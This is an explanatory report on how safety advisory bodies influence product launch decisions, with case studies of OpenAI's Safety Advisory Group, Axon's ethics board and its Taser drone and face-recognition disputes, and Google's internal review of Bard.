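# How Internal Safety Advisory Bodies Influence Launch Decisions at AI Companies

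## What safety advisers do before a launch, and how to tell whether they mattered

AI companies often ask a group or one named person to judge whether a product is safe enough to release. This advisory body may be inside or outside the company, but it does not run the product. It advises on launch decisions, which are choices to release a model or feature, change it, delay it, restrict who gets it, or cancel it. A model is the trained system itself, and a feature is something the company builds on top of a model, such as a voice mode or a companion character.

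Some advisory bodies are only told about a launch, and a few can stop one. Charters and company policies usually give a fair idea of these formal powers. It is much harder to tell whether the advice changed anything, because that requires knowing what the company would have done without it.

### From training to a go/no-go decision

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages on the path to release. During research, engineers keep the model in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). During internal deployment, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. During external deployment, customers get the model.

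The review follows a safety framework, a company's published rules that link a model's dangerous abilities to safeguards and to named decision makers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model first goes through automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon.

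Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for more evidence. That evidence may come from a red team (people who attack or probe a system to find harmful behaviour) or from outside organisations.

For a model over a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists how severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each route to harm, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the residual risk that remains with them in place. The SAG may then recommend deployment, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, receives the recommendation and decides whether to accept the residual risk and whether to launch.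 The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

These steps come from the April 2025 version. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the document. The company has also argued for starting review earlier. Its September 2026 statement, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards. This would matter for advisers, because a reviewer who first sees a finished model a week before launch has few options besides delay.

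Many products never go through SAG review. The 2025 framework concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A chat feature that leaves some users lonelier or more distressed falls far below that threshold, and OpenAI handles such harms elsewhere in its safety work. OpenAI can therefore release such a feature without SAG review and break no rule. A bypass occurs only when a launch or test never goes to the body that was supposed to review it.

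### The kinds of advisory body

Six kinds recur at AI and technology companies:

- An outside ethics board brings together experts from other organisations who meet now and then to judge products or policies. Axon, a maker of police equipment, had one.
- A wellbeing council consists of outside specialists, for instance in mental health, who advise on how a product affects its users. OpenAI has one.
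- An internal review team, such as the SAG, consists of employees who examine the evidence on a product they do not manage.
- A board committee, such as the SSC, consists of directors who oversee the executives.
- A named safety officer is one person who answers for a safety framework. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report breaches of the rules under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.
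- An outside tester is an organisation independent of the developer that examines a model, such as the research groups METR and Apollo Research or a government AI institute.

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out that employees get information more easily than outsiders and understand how the company works. But they also find it harder to play an adversarial role, have less protection if management dislikes their advice, and belong to a body that management can dissolve. Outsiders are more independent, but they depend on public information and whatever the company chooses to share.

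This dependence is acute for outside testers. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers across the industry often get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many testers also have only "black-box" access, which lets them question a model and read its output but not inspect its internal workings. The main danger is a false negative, where testing misses a dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues think deeper access would make false negatives rarer. They concede that it also raises the risk of leaks and takes up the developer's staff time, but they expect ordinary safeguards from other industries to contain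 both problems.

### A ladder of formal power

The weakest formal right an advisory body can have is the right to be informed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, has at least this right, since Anthropic has been required to brief it regularly since April 2026. People who receive a briefing can ask awkward questions, but a right to briefings does not oblige anyone to wait for their opinion.

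Consultation also gives advisers a chance to speak before the decision. The SAG has this role. OpenAI's rules require its recommendation on every launch they cover, but also let leadership decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". If leadership goes ahead against the advice, it is making an override, which it is entitled to do. Outside experts have an even weaker claim to be consulted. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document on the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek their input.

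A stronger power is the right to a written answer, which requires the company to record which advice it took, which it rejected, and why. This doesn't change who makes the launch decision. OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss, a pair of models it released for anyone to download. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for assessing the models' dangers, and the document that accompanied the models listed the recommendations OpenAI had applied and its reasons. But this was voluntary, and a company that answers by choice can decline the next time. The May 2026 framework does commit OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, with the SAG's recommendations as one input, but this justification for the launch need not address each objection.

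A body has the power of consent when a launch cannot go ahead without its agreement. If the product's managers cannot override a refusal on their own, the body has a veto. A veto need not be absolute. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a contract might let a company's directors overrule an ethics board if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board did. A body's consent may also be required for something narrower than the launch. For example, Anthropic's Trust must approve the outside reviewers the company chooses for its risk reports.

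The strongest power is to halt a launch on one's own initiative. A body with only a right of consent must wait for a submission, so it can do little about a product that nobody submits. The SSC has the stronger power on paper, since OpenAI (2025) describes it as able to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. To use such a power, a body must know about the problem and be able to meet. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board that can convene only at the company's request cannot respond properly to an emergency, and that a high quorum or majority requirement makes a board less likely to act.

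The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, suggests that today's bodies are not very far up this ladder. It describes company safety frameworks as having "weak teeth", in part because some lack clear decision authority. It urges OpenAI to end leadership's ability to override the SAG, and says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but OpenAI's own rules confirm that leadership can override the SAG.

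Schuett and colleagues note that even an outside board with a binding contract cannot physically force a company to comply; the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, and its power concerned content on Facebook and Instagram. Advisers with little formal power can still put pressure on a company by publishing their objections or resigning. Employees who agree with them can also threaten to leave, which is a serious threat where talent is scarce.

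### Appointment, information and publication

Two bodies on the same rung can differ greatly in practice, partly because of who chooses their members. OpenAI's leadership appoints everyone on the SAG for one-year terms, including the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Members can still give unwelcome advice, but the people who receive it decide whether they are reappointed. Schuett and colleagues recommend letting an ethics board choose its own later members, and allowing removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, never because of a substantive decision. A company that pays a board directly can also use the payments as leverage. Paying through a trust that the company funds several years ahead weakens that leverage.

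Control over information probably matters more. A company may withhold facts, deliver them late, or bury an important one in a long document, even without intending to mislead. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to cross-check several sources and build relationships with a few trusted employees, but part-time members tend to lack the time. If an adviser approves a launch after seeing only part of the evidence, the company can cite the approval in public even though it shows little about the product's safety.

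The right to publish gives advisers leverage and lets outsiders compare the advice with the outcome. Companies commonly attach conditions to this right. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would work as assessors on OpenAI's premises. The protocols for their work cover publication and disclosure periods, dispute resolution, and conflicts of interest.

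### What counts as influence

Advisers' influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without their advice. A company may do what a warning recommended for unrelated reasons, or it may launch on schedule but with changes made because of the warning.

A hypothetical company plans to release a voice companion on 1 March. On 5 February the head of infrastructure tells executives that the servers will not be ready until mid-April. On 10 February the company's wellbeing council warns that the companion keeps distressed teenagers talking late into the night, and asks for a delay until engineers have built a tool to detect crises. On 20 February the company moves the launch to 15 April and announces that it wants to "get safety right". The council had no influence on the date, because the launch would have moved to 15 April without its warning. Someone who saw only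 the warning and the announcement would conclude that the council caused the delay.

The council may have changed the product even if it did not change the launch date. This would be true if the engineers used the extra six weeks to build the crisis tool, but without the council would have spent them on new voices. An evaluator therefore has to assess the council's influence on the date, the design, the safeguards, and who gets access separately. Small changes deserve particular attention because reviewers may aim for them. OpenAI's rules tell the SAG to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, so there would be few cancelled launches even if the SAG worked well.

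Overlap between reviewers makes a board's influence harder to measure. Schuett and colleagues regard an ethics board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates what other parts of a company already do. A board's correct warning makes little difference if the security team would have caught the same flaw a week later. A board can even have a negative influence, since other teams may check less carefully when they expect the board to do it. It can also have influence without giving advice. For example, a product manager may drop a risky option because they are sure the reviewers would object, which leaves no record of an objection.

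The best evidence that advisers mattered would be a dated plan from before their advice, a later plan changed exactly as they asked, and no other sufficient reason for the change. Such evidence is rarely public, and what is public is biased in predictable ways.

Advisers' successes mostly stay private. When a team fixes a problem before release, neither the company nor the adviser has much reason to publicise the earlier, worse version, and confidentiality terms may forbid it. METR faced such a restriction with gpt-oss. Its draft report compared an early version of an OpenAI paper with the published one while discussing how OpenAI had followed up a recommendation. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR did so, and says its conclusions did not change. But outsiders need such before-and-after comparisons to measure an adviser's influence.

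Leaks are biased the other way. People seldom go to a journalist or a lawyer because a review went smoothly, so leaked documents and lawsuits over-represent the times when managers dismissed advisers' concerns. Schuett and colleagues similarly note that the reports a board relies on may be too positive when they come from management and too negative when they come from whistleblowers.

Companies have a motive to present any delay as caution, since safety sounds like a better reason than late servers. That explanation may be partly true. But the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI diverged from their companies' conduct, so a company's account of its own restraint needs supporting evidence. Routine disclosure is of limited help. OpenAI publishes a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards, when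 the model launches. If the company abandons a model after a warning, it may never publish a card for it, so the public record can be thinnest in the cases where advice had the largest effect.

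## Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon Enterprise makes the Taser, a weapon that fires electrified barbs, and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. From 2018 to 2022 it had an AI ethics board, which advised against face recognition on body cameras and against a drone armed with a Taser. The board had a right to be consulted but no power to stop a product. Axon kept face recognition off its cameras for six years and then began a field trial. It announced the drone despite the board's advice, and paused work on it when most of the board resigned.

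### What Axon promised the board

Axon announced the board on 26 April 2018 and said it would provide expert guidance, with particular attention to how AI affects communities (Axon, 2018). The company also promised one or two public reports a year on the board's work, according to Biometric Update's *Axon creates AI-focused ethics board*.

The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) gives the fullest description of the arrangement. The board then had eleven members, with backgrounds in computer science, privacy, civil liberties, public policy and policing. Axon chose the first members, and the board suggested and ratified later ones. Each member could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided the board's staff, and Axon paid it $20,000 towards the cost. The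 centre's director, Barry Friedman, had a seat on the board and later chaired it.

The board's members wrote that their purpose was to advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products". The closest thing to a charter was a set of operating principles, written as commitments from Axon. The company promised to give the board a chance to discuss any technology under consideration that had substantial ethical risks, and to discuss any ethically troubling product with the board before launching it. It also promised the board information about its algorithms, such as the data behind them and the steps taken against bias.

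The non-disclosure agreements that members signed became important in 2022. They covered products in development. Members could discuss a product freely once Axon made it public, but had to keep quiet about any product Axon dropped before then.

In its first year the board was satisfied with the arrangement. It reported that Axon had never refused a request for information, although members once learned of a product shortly before the meeting to discuss it. But most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited had declined to join, some partly because of the non-disclosure agreements. On the day of the first meeting, about forty civil rights groups wrote to tell the board that real-time face recognition on body cameras was unethical regardless of safeguards.

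### The 2019 advice on face recognition

The board spent more time on face recognition than on any other product in its first year. It considered three possible uses: identifying a driver who had forgotten their licence, finding missing people, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. In June 2019 it concluded that the technology was too unreliable for body cameras. Moving cameras and poor light produced many false and missed matches, and the software did worse on people of colour, women and young people. The board said nobody should deploy the technology until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across groups. Members had begun to discuss whether a body camera with face recognition could ever be ethical, and planned to return to that question only once the technology met these conditions. The board recommended that Axon commit not to develop face-matching products.

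Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, partly accepted this on the day the report came out. He said that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", in a statement quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. The board had asked Axon not to develop the products, but Smith promised only not to sell them for the time being.

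The advice probably did not change what Axon sold in 2019. The company had already told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, and Smith cited technical limits as well as ethics. The board also noted that camera batteries could not support continuous face scanning through a shift. Large technology companies also stopped selling face recognition to police around this time, under pressure from civil liberties campaigners. The board probably contributed by getting Axon to commit publicly and by giving outsiders a list of conditions against which to judge any change of mind.

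The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the board with Axon's withdrawal of a new software tool for collecting data from social media. That would be a stronger case of influence, since a product existed, but the claim rests on the members' own account.

### A year of work on a police pilot

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser module called ION, which police could attach to drones and robots. The main account of the review is *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023). The nine members who later resigned wrote it with Policing Project staff, so it is one side's version, though it also sets out the case for the pilot.

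The board considered only the use it found most compelling. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person from further away often use a gun. A drone could bring the Taser within range and might save that person's life. The board first designed a pilot with every safeguard it wanted, then voted on whether Axon should run it. A human would decide on each shot, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with the law and police policy. Police would need authorisation from a legislature, and Axon could disable the weapon if a customer misused it.

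It was unclear whether officers use Tasers instead of guns or instead of milder force. Axon paid for a literature review, which found only three studies that addressed cause and effect. In Chicago, Tasers raised overall use of force by 10% without a matching fall in firearm use, although force declined after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found 23% more use of force on shifts with Taser-equipped officers, but more aggressive officers may have signed up for Tasers first. In a Las Vegas training exercise, officers did replace some higher levels of force with Tasers, but they were in no danger.

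In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. The four in favour pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and thought the safeguards were strong enough for a trial in a few cities. The eight doubted that the safeguards would hold in practice. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, many of which enforce their own rules poorly, and officers fired by one agency often find work at another. A successful pilot could lead to sales well beyond the careful departments the board had designed it for, and Axon could not have answered this objection by improving the drone.

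The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also insisted on the controls a responsible pilot program would need. They had begun writing a public report but had not yet explained their reasoning to Axon when the company announced a different plan for the drone.

### The school drone and the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the board's vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser-armed drones to stop mass shootings. The drones would sit in places such as school ceilings, and a remote operator would fly them using the school's cameras. Fortune (2022) reported that the operator could ram the drone into the attacker if the Taser failed. Axon said a working proof of concept would be ready the following year.

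The board learned of the plan shortly before Axon announced it. Friedman called an emergency video meeting two nights before the announcement, according to *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022), a news report reposted in a newsletter. He later told The Markup that he had "begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the board (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

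Axon bypassed its board on the school drone, because the board had briefly discussed school shootings as a possible use but had never evaluated it or proposed safeguards for it. Running the police pilot would only have overridden the board, which the company was entitled to do. Although Axon could argue that announcing a plan is not launching a product, its operating principles as published in 2019 required the board's discussion to happen while the company was still considering a risky technology. The members therefore had good grounds for calling the announcement a broken promise.

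Nine of the twelve members resigned on Monday 6 June, four days after the announcement. They wrote that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". They objected to constant surveillance in schools, which they had long warned Axon against, and saw no realistic chance that the drones would stop mass shootings. Some later news stories report eight resignations or a board of thirteen, but nine people signed the statement, and the former members say the board had twelve members. Only eight had voted against the police pilot, so at least one of those who resigned had voted for it and could accept an armed drone under strict conditions, but not the way Axon had acted.

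Smith had defended the plan in an Associated Press interview the week before, rejecting the charge of exploiting the shootings and arguing that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. But Axon halted the project on the day of the resignations, as MPR News reported in *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). In a statement carried by Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), the company said it had meant "to initiate a conversation".

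### Why resigning worked better than voting

Axon could easily set the vote aside because it was not binding, concerned a different use of the drone, and was known to hardly anyone outside the company. While ION was confidential, non-disclosure agreements limited what board members could say in public. Axon removed that limit by announcing the drone. Members could then explain their objections to reporters, and Axon, which marketed itself as responsible, had to answer experts it had chosen. If Axon had developed the drone quietly, members could still have resigned, but they could not have fully explained why.

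The timing suggests that the resignations had an effect. Smith was still promoting the drone in the days after the announcement, and Axon paused the project as soon as the members left. Friedman and colleagues also present the pause as a response to the resignations. But others had objected to the plan too. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose surveillance litigation director was one of the nine, thanked social media protesters for helping to thwart it. The public record does not show how much of the pressure came from the board members and how much from other critics. Axon also gave up little by pausing, because it had no finished drone to withdraw.

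The resignations also ended the board's leverage. The board disbanded soon afterwards, so none of the original reviewers remained when Axon returned to either product.

### The drone after the pause

On 1 September 2022 Axon announced a successor, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which it described as a merger of the ethics board with a community panel it had set up in 2021 (TMCnet, 2022). The council's members are community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain. Axon calls the council independent. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council gives its views on only a limited number of early-stage products each year. The old board could not examine everything either, but Axon had promised in writing to consult it on any technology with substantial ethical risks.

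Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. Friedman and colleagues wrote that by January 2023 Smith was meeting teachers, policymakers and members of the public to build acceptance for them. That month Policing Project (2023) criticised Axon for continuing to push the idea at its TASERCON event. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. The Markup's *Private Companies Like Axon Expand Their Reach with Public Dollars* (2023) describes some Sky-Hero machines that can distract people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle.

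Axon named drones and robotics among its products in an October 2026 press release for a new body camera, but did not mention a Taser-armed drone (Axon, 2026). This is only weak evidence that the project remains on hold, because a camera launch would be an odd place to announce such a drone. The resignations seem to have delayed the drone but not persuaded Axon to abandon it.

### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

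On 2 December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of body cameras with face recognition. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) said that up to 50 officers would take part and that the force was the first in the world to test these Axon cameras. The software looked for 6,341 people whom police had flagged as dangerous or likely to escape, and another 724 with serious warrants, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado.

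Officers did not learn of matches while on patrol. Staff checked the results later at the station. This lowered one risk the board had raised in 2019, that a false match could lead an officer to treat an innocent person as a threat. But police hope to eventually use the system for live warnings.

Friedman objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or outside vetting, and asked it to publish its evaluations. "They found an agency willing to go ahead and they're just going ahead," Friedman told the Associated Press. Smith (2025) had already responded to such concerns in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, calling the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a launch. Smith argued that the technology had become much more accurate and the rules for its use clearer, and promised human review of every match. Smith also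 wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights" from the new council, but did not say what the council had advised or whether it supported the trial.

Axon has not fully shown that it met the 2019 conditions. The company may well be right about accuracy, but it did not publish the results that would show it. The conditions also included equal performance, and Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. The old board had also wanted communities to decide through an open, democratic process before police adopted face recognition.

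In Edmonton, even the privacy review came late, because Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the day of the announcement. Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment* quotes reports that the police said they did not need the commissioner's feedback for a trial and that the commissioner disagreed. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) noted that the review was still going on in April 2026 and that the city's police commission had no objections.

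Axon had declined to name the supplier of the face-matching software, but documents obtained by CBC News identified it as the Israeli company Corsight AI. A fault had also stopped the matching for a week, and police asked to extend the trial into January, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*.

Axon's October 2026 announcement of the Body 5 camera does not list face recognition among its features. The camera has 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, which Axon says is partly for features it has not yet developed.

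## Google's 2019 advisory council and the review of Bard

In 2019 Google set up an outside ethics council and dissolved it nine days later. Google's own staff also reviewed its AI products, and for several years executives held back chatbots on safety grounds. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google sped up its reviews. In March 2023 it released its chatbot Bard, although two reviewers had recommended against it, according to news reports based on unnamed insiders. The reviewers' manager had changed their assessment before it went to senior leaders.

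### An outside council that lasted nine days

Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Kent Walker (2019), the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that it would consider difficult questions, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, under Google's AI Principles, a set of ethical rules from June 2018. The eight members included a behavioural economist, a philosopher and a former US deputy secretary of state. They were to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The council would offer "diverse perspectives", but Walker's announcement gave it no power over launches.

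The council's members included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. By 1 April almost a thousand Google employees, academics and others had signed a letter protesting the council's makeup, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). Much of the anger was about James. On 4 April Google ended the council, saying it "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment, and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

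The council never reviewed a product, so nobody can tell whether Google would have followed its advice.

### How Google held back its early chatbots

Inside Google, the Responsible Innovation team, directed by Jen Gennai, was in charge of upholding the AI Principles. Launch questions could also go to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of Google executives with a name similar to the outside council's. Its members included Walker and Jeff Dean, the head of research and AI, according to a January 2023 New York Times story republished by Khaleej Times.

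Google scored products in several categories to measure whether they were ready for the public. But two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023). The exceptions were research papers and Google Cloud's products and customer deals. Gennai's team also had to review AI research in sensitive areas, such as biometrics or children.

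Google did stop some chatbots from being released. One was Meena, which engineer Daniel De Freitas had started as a side project and Google described in a 2020 research paper. The team wanted to release it, at least to a limited group. Google's leadership refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager. His account comes from a Wall Street Journal article republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

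Noam Shazeer, a senior engineer, joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer tried to get it into Google Assistant and asked for a public demonstration, but executives turned them down again. In late 2021 the two left to found Character Technologies, which lets people chat with invented and historical characters. According to the engineer Blake Lemoine, Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but decided against it after he claimed that the system was sentient. Google has said that his concerns lacked merit.

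Meena is fairly good evidence that safety standards could affect a launch at Google. The team proposed a release, and leadership rejected it, citing safety. But executives also had a commercial reason to be careful. A chatbot that insulted people or invented facts could damage Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Google's spokesman mentioned only "various reasons" for keeping the chatbot from wider release. Google also had less to lose commercially by waiting when no competitor had a popular chatbot. The rejection did not keep the technology from the public for long, since Meena's creators released similar chatbots through their own company.

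Google's ethics staff had meanwhile learned that criticism could be risky. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its ethical AI team until Gebru lost her job in December 2020 and Mitchell lost hers in February 2021, after Google blocked their paper on the dangers of large language models. Google denied firing Gebru and accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct. More than a dozen current and former employees described these departures to Bloomberg as a turning point. Google promised in 2021 to double its AI ethics team, but layoffs in January 2023 removed at least three people from the responsible AI team, including its head of governance and programs.

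### Faster reviews after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within nine days Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had decided to prepare a range of AI products immediately, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Walker's staff had spent weeks preparing for an executive meeting on the safety of Google's products. On a Friday afternoon Walker told them the agenda had changed and they needed new slides. He now had to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council to give up its usual caution.

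Gennai attended the council's meeting and later described it to her staff, in a recording that the New York Times reviewed. She said Walker told the executives that releasing AI was "the company priority", asked for their concerns, and added, "Let's get in line." Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards. This account appears in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, which republished an April 2023 New York Times story.

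Khaleej Times reported on an internal slide presentation that set out how Google's reviews would change. A fast track called the "Green Lane" pushed the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Google also planned to find ways for the teams developing AI to review their own work, and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Self-review was probably the most serious threat to the reviewers' influence, since a team that wants to launch has a reason to judge its own product leniently. The slides set stricter standards for the planned chatbot version of Google's search engine than for most other products. Google would prioritize accuracy and safety for the chatbot, while for other products it would try to curb problems such as hate speech rather than prevent them.

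Gennai told her team in December that some compromises might be necessary. Products would still need to score 100% in areas such as child safety, but for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough to launch. Employees also told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's flaws if the company called it an "experiment". They said managers had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI products. Google responded that responsible AI remained a top priority.

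### What the reviewers wrote about Bard

Google announced Bard, which used LaMDA technology, on 6 February 2023 and asked employees to test it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third found that its scuba diving advice could cause serious injury or death. That month, an employee posted a message in an internal group asking Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. But Insurance Journal reported that some employees thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

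Gennai's team had already listed general dangers of chatbots, which could give false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people carry out mass harassment online. In March, two of the team's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that the reviewers believed Bard was not ready despite its safeguards and recommended blocking its release. The same sources said Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources similarly said Gennai had overruled an evaluation that found Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

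Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and called it an experiment.

### Gennai's explanation

Gennai gave both news organisations a different account of the edits. She told the New York Times that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms" for consideration.

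Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and "escalated the resulting analysis" to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business. She said the group decided that a "limited experimental launch" was appropriate, with continued pre-training (in which a model learns from large amounts of text), stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She told the New York Times that these measures made the chatbot safer. Google added that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates.

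Gennai's account is compatible with much of what the unnamed sources said. She did not deny in either statement that she removed the recommendation, and her point about the reviewers' role would justify removing it. She could also have added risks to the list while describing them as less serious. The main dispute is over how serious the risks were. Neither Google nor the reporters published the two versions of the document, so outsiders cannot tell whether she corrected errors or weakened a sound warning. The two news reports may also share some sources.

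There is a reasonable case for separating the description of risks from the decision to accept them. Reviewers may know a lot about a chatbot's failures but little about the company's other plans, and executives answer for the launch. A manager should also correct a report that contains mistakes. On this view, Gennai kept her reviewers to their proper task and sent the decision to people with the authority to make it.

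But a recommendation against launch is useful even if the person giving it has no power to decide. From the original evaluation, the senior leaders would have learned that the two people who had examined Bard for risks thought it should not be released. Gennai could have sent them that evaluation with a note explaining her corrections and why she disagreed. Nothing in her statements indicates that she did. The label "experiment" was supposed to make the public more forgiving. By Gennai's account, her rule meant that the label also took away the reviewers' chance to object to the launch. The group that decided included product and business leaders, whose teams stood to gain from a release.

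The reviewers did examine Bard, so the launch did not bypass them. Senior leaders overrode the reviewers' recommendation if they knew of it and went ahead anyway, but if Gennai's edits kept it from them, they could not consider it. Rules that require a company to consult its reviewers can miss this withholding of information, since the company can still show that a review took place and that executives received a report.

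Forwarding the original evaluation would probably not have stopped the launch. Pichai was pushing hard for releases, Google had already announced Bard, and Microsoft had introduced a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February. The leaders may also have learned of the objections from the employees' discussions. The reviewers could still have affected the safeguards or the number of users who got access. Google's statement that internal debates led to a limited experiment suggests some influence of this kind. But Bloomberg's sources said the idea of calling products experiments dated from December, so it cannot have come from the March evaluation.

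### Who can stop a launch at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, now develops the Gemini models, which replaced the technology behind Bard. How much power reviewers had remained unclear at first after the change. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former employee said that reviewers could ask teams to test products in development, but that the teams could refuse. The employee blamed Gemini's troubled launch on product teams and fairness staff answering to different leaders. This is one person's account, but it resembles what Bloomberg's sources had said about voluntary reviews.

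Google DeepMind first published a safety framework in May 2024. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), version 2.0, from February 2025, named three bodies that might review and approve plans for handling dangerous abilities: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) The framework called for "appropriate" bodies "such as" these to approve the plans, which is different from approving a launch, and did not make any one body responsible for every plan. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically check how staff carried out the plans.

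Version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, was still the latest on Google DeepMind's list in late July. It is clearer about the need for approval but names no council or officer. When a model reaches one of the framework's capability thresholds for misuse, Google can release it externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). For the more dangerous thresholds, staff must also write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced the risk enough. Similar approval rules cover certain risky uses of models inside Google. The framework's three-sentence section on governance states that Google has clearly divided responsibility for risks across the organisation and has procedures for escalating concerns.

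*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis by a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research group, welcomes the new version's earlier warning thresholds but calls the governance section thin because Google does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The second omission matters particularly given the review of Bard, in which reviewers disagreed with their manager, who controlled what went to senior leaders.

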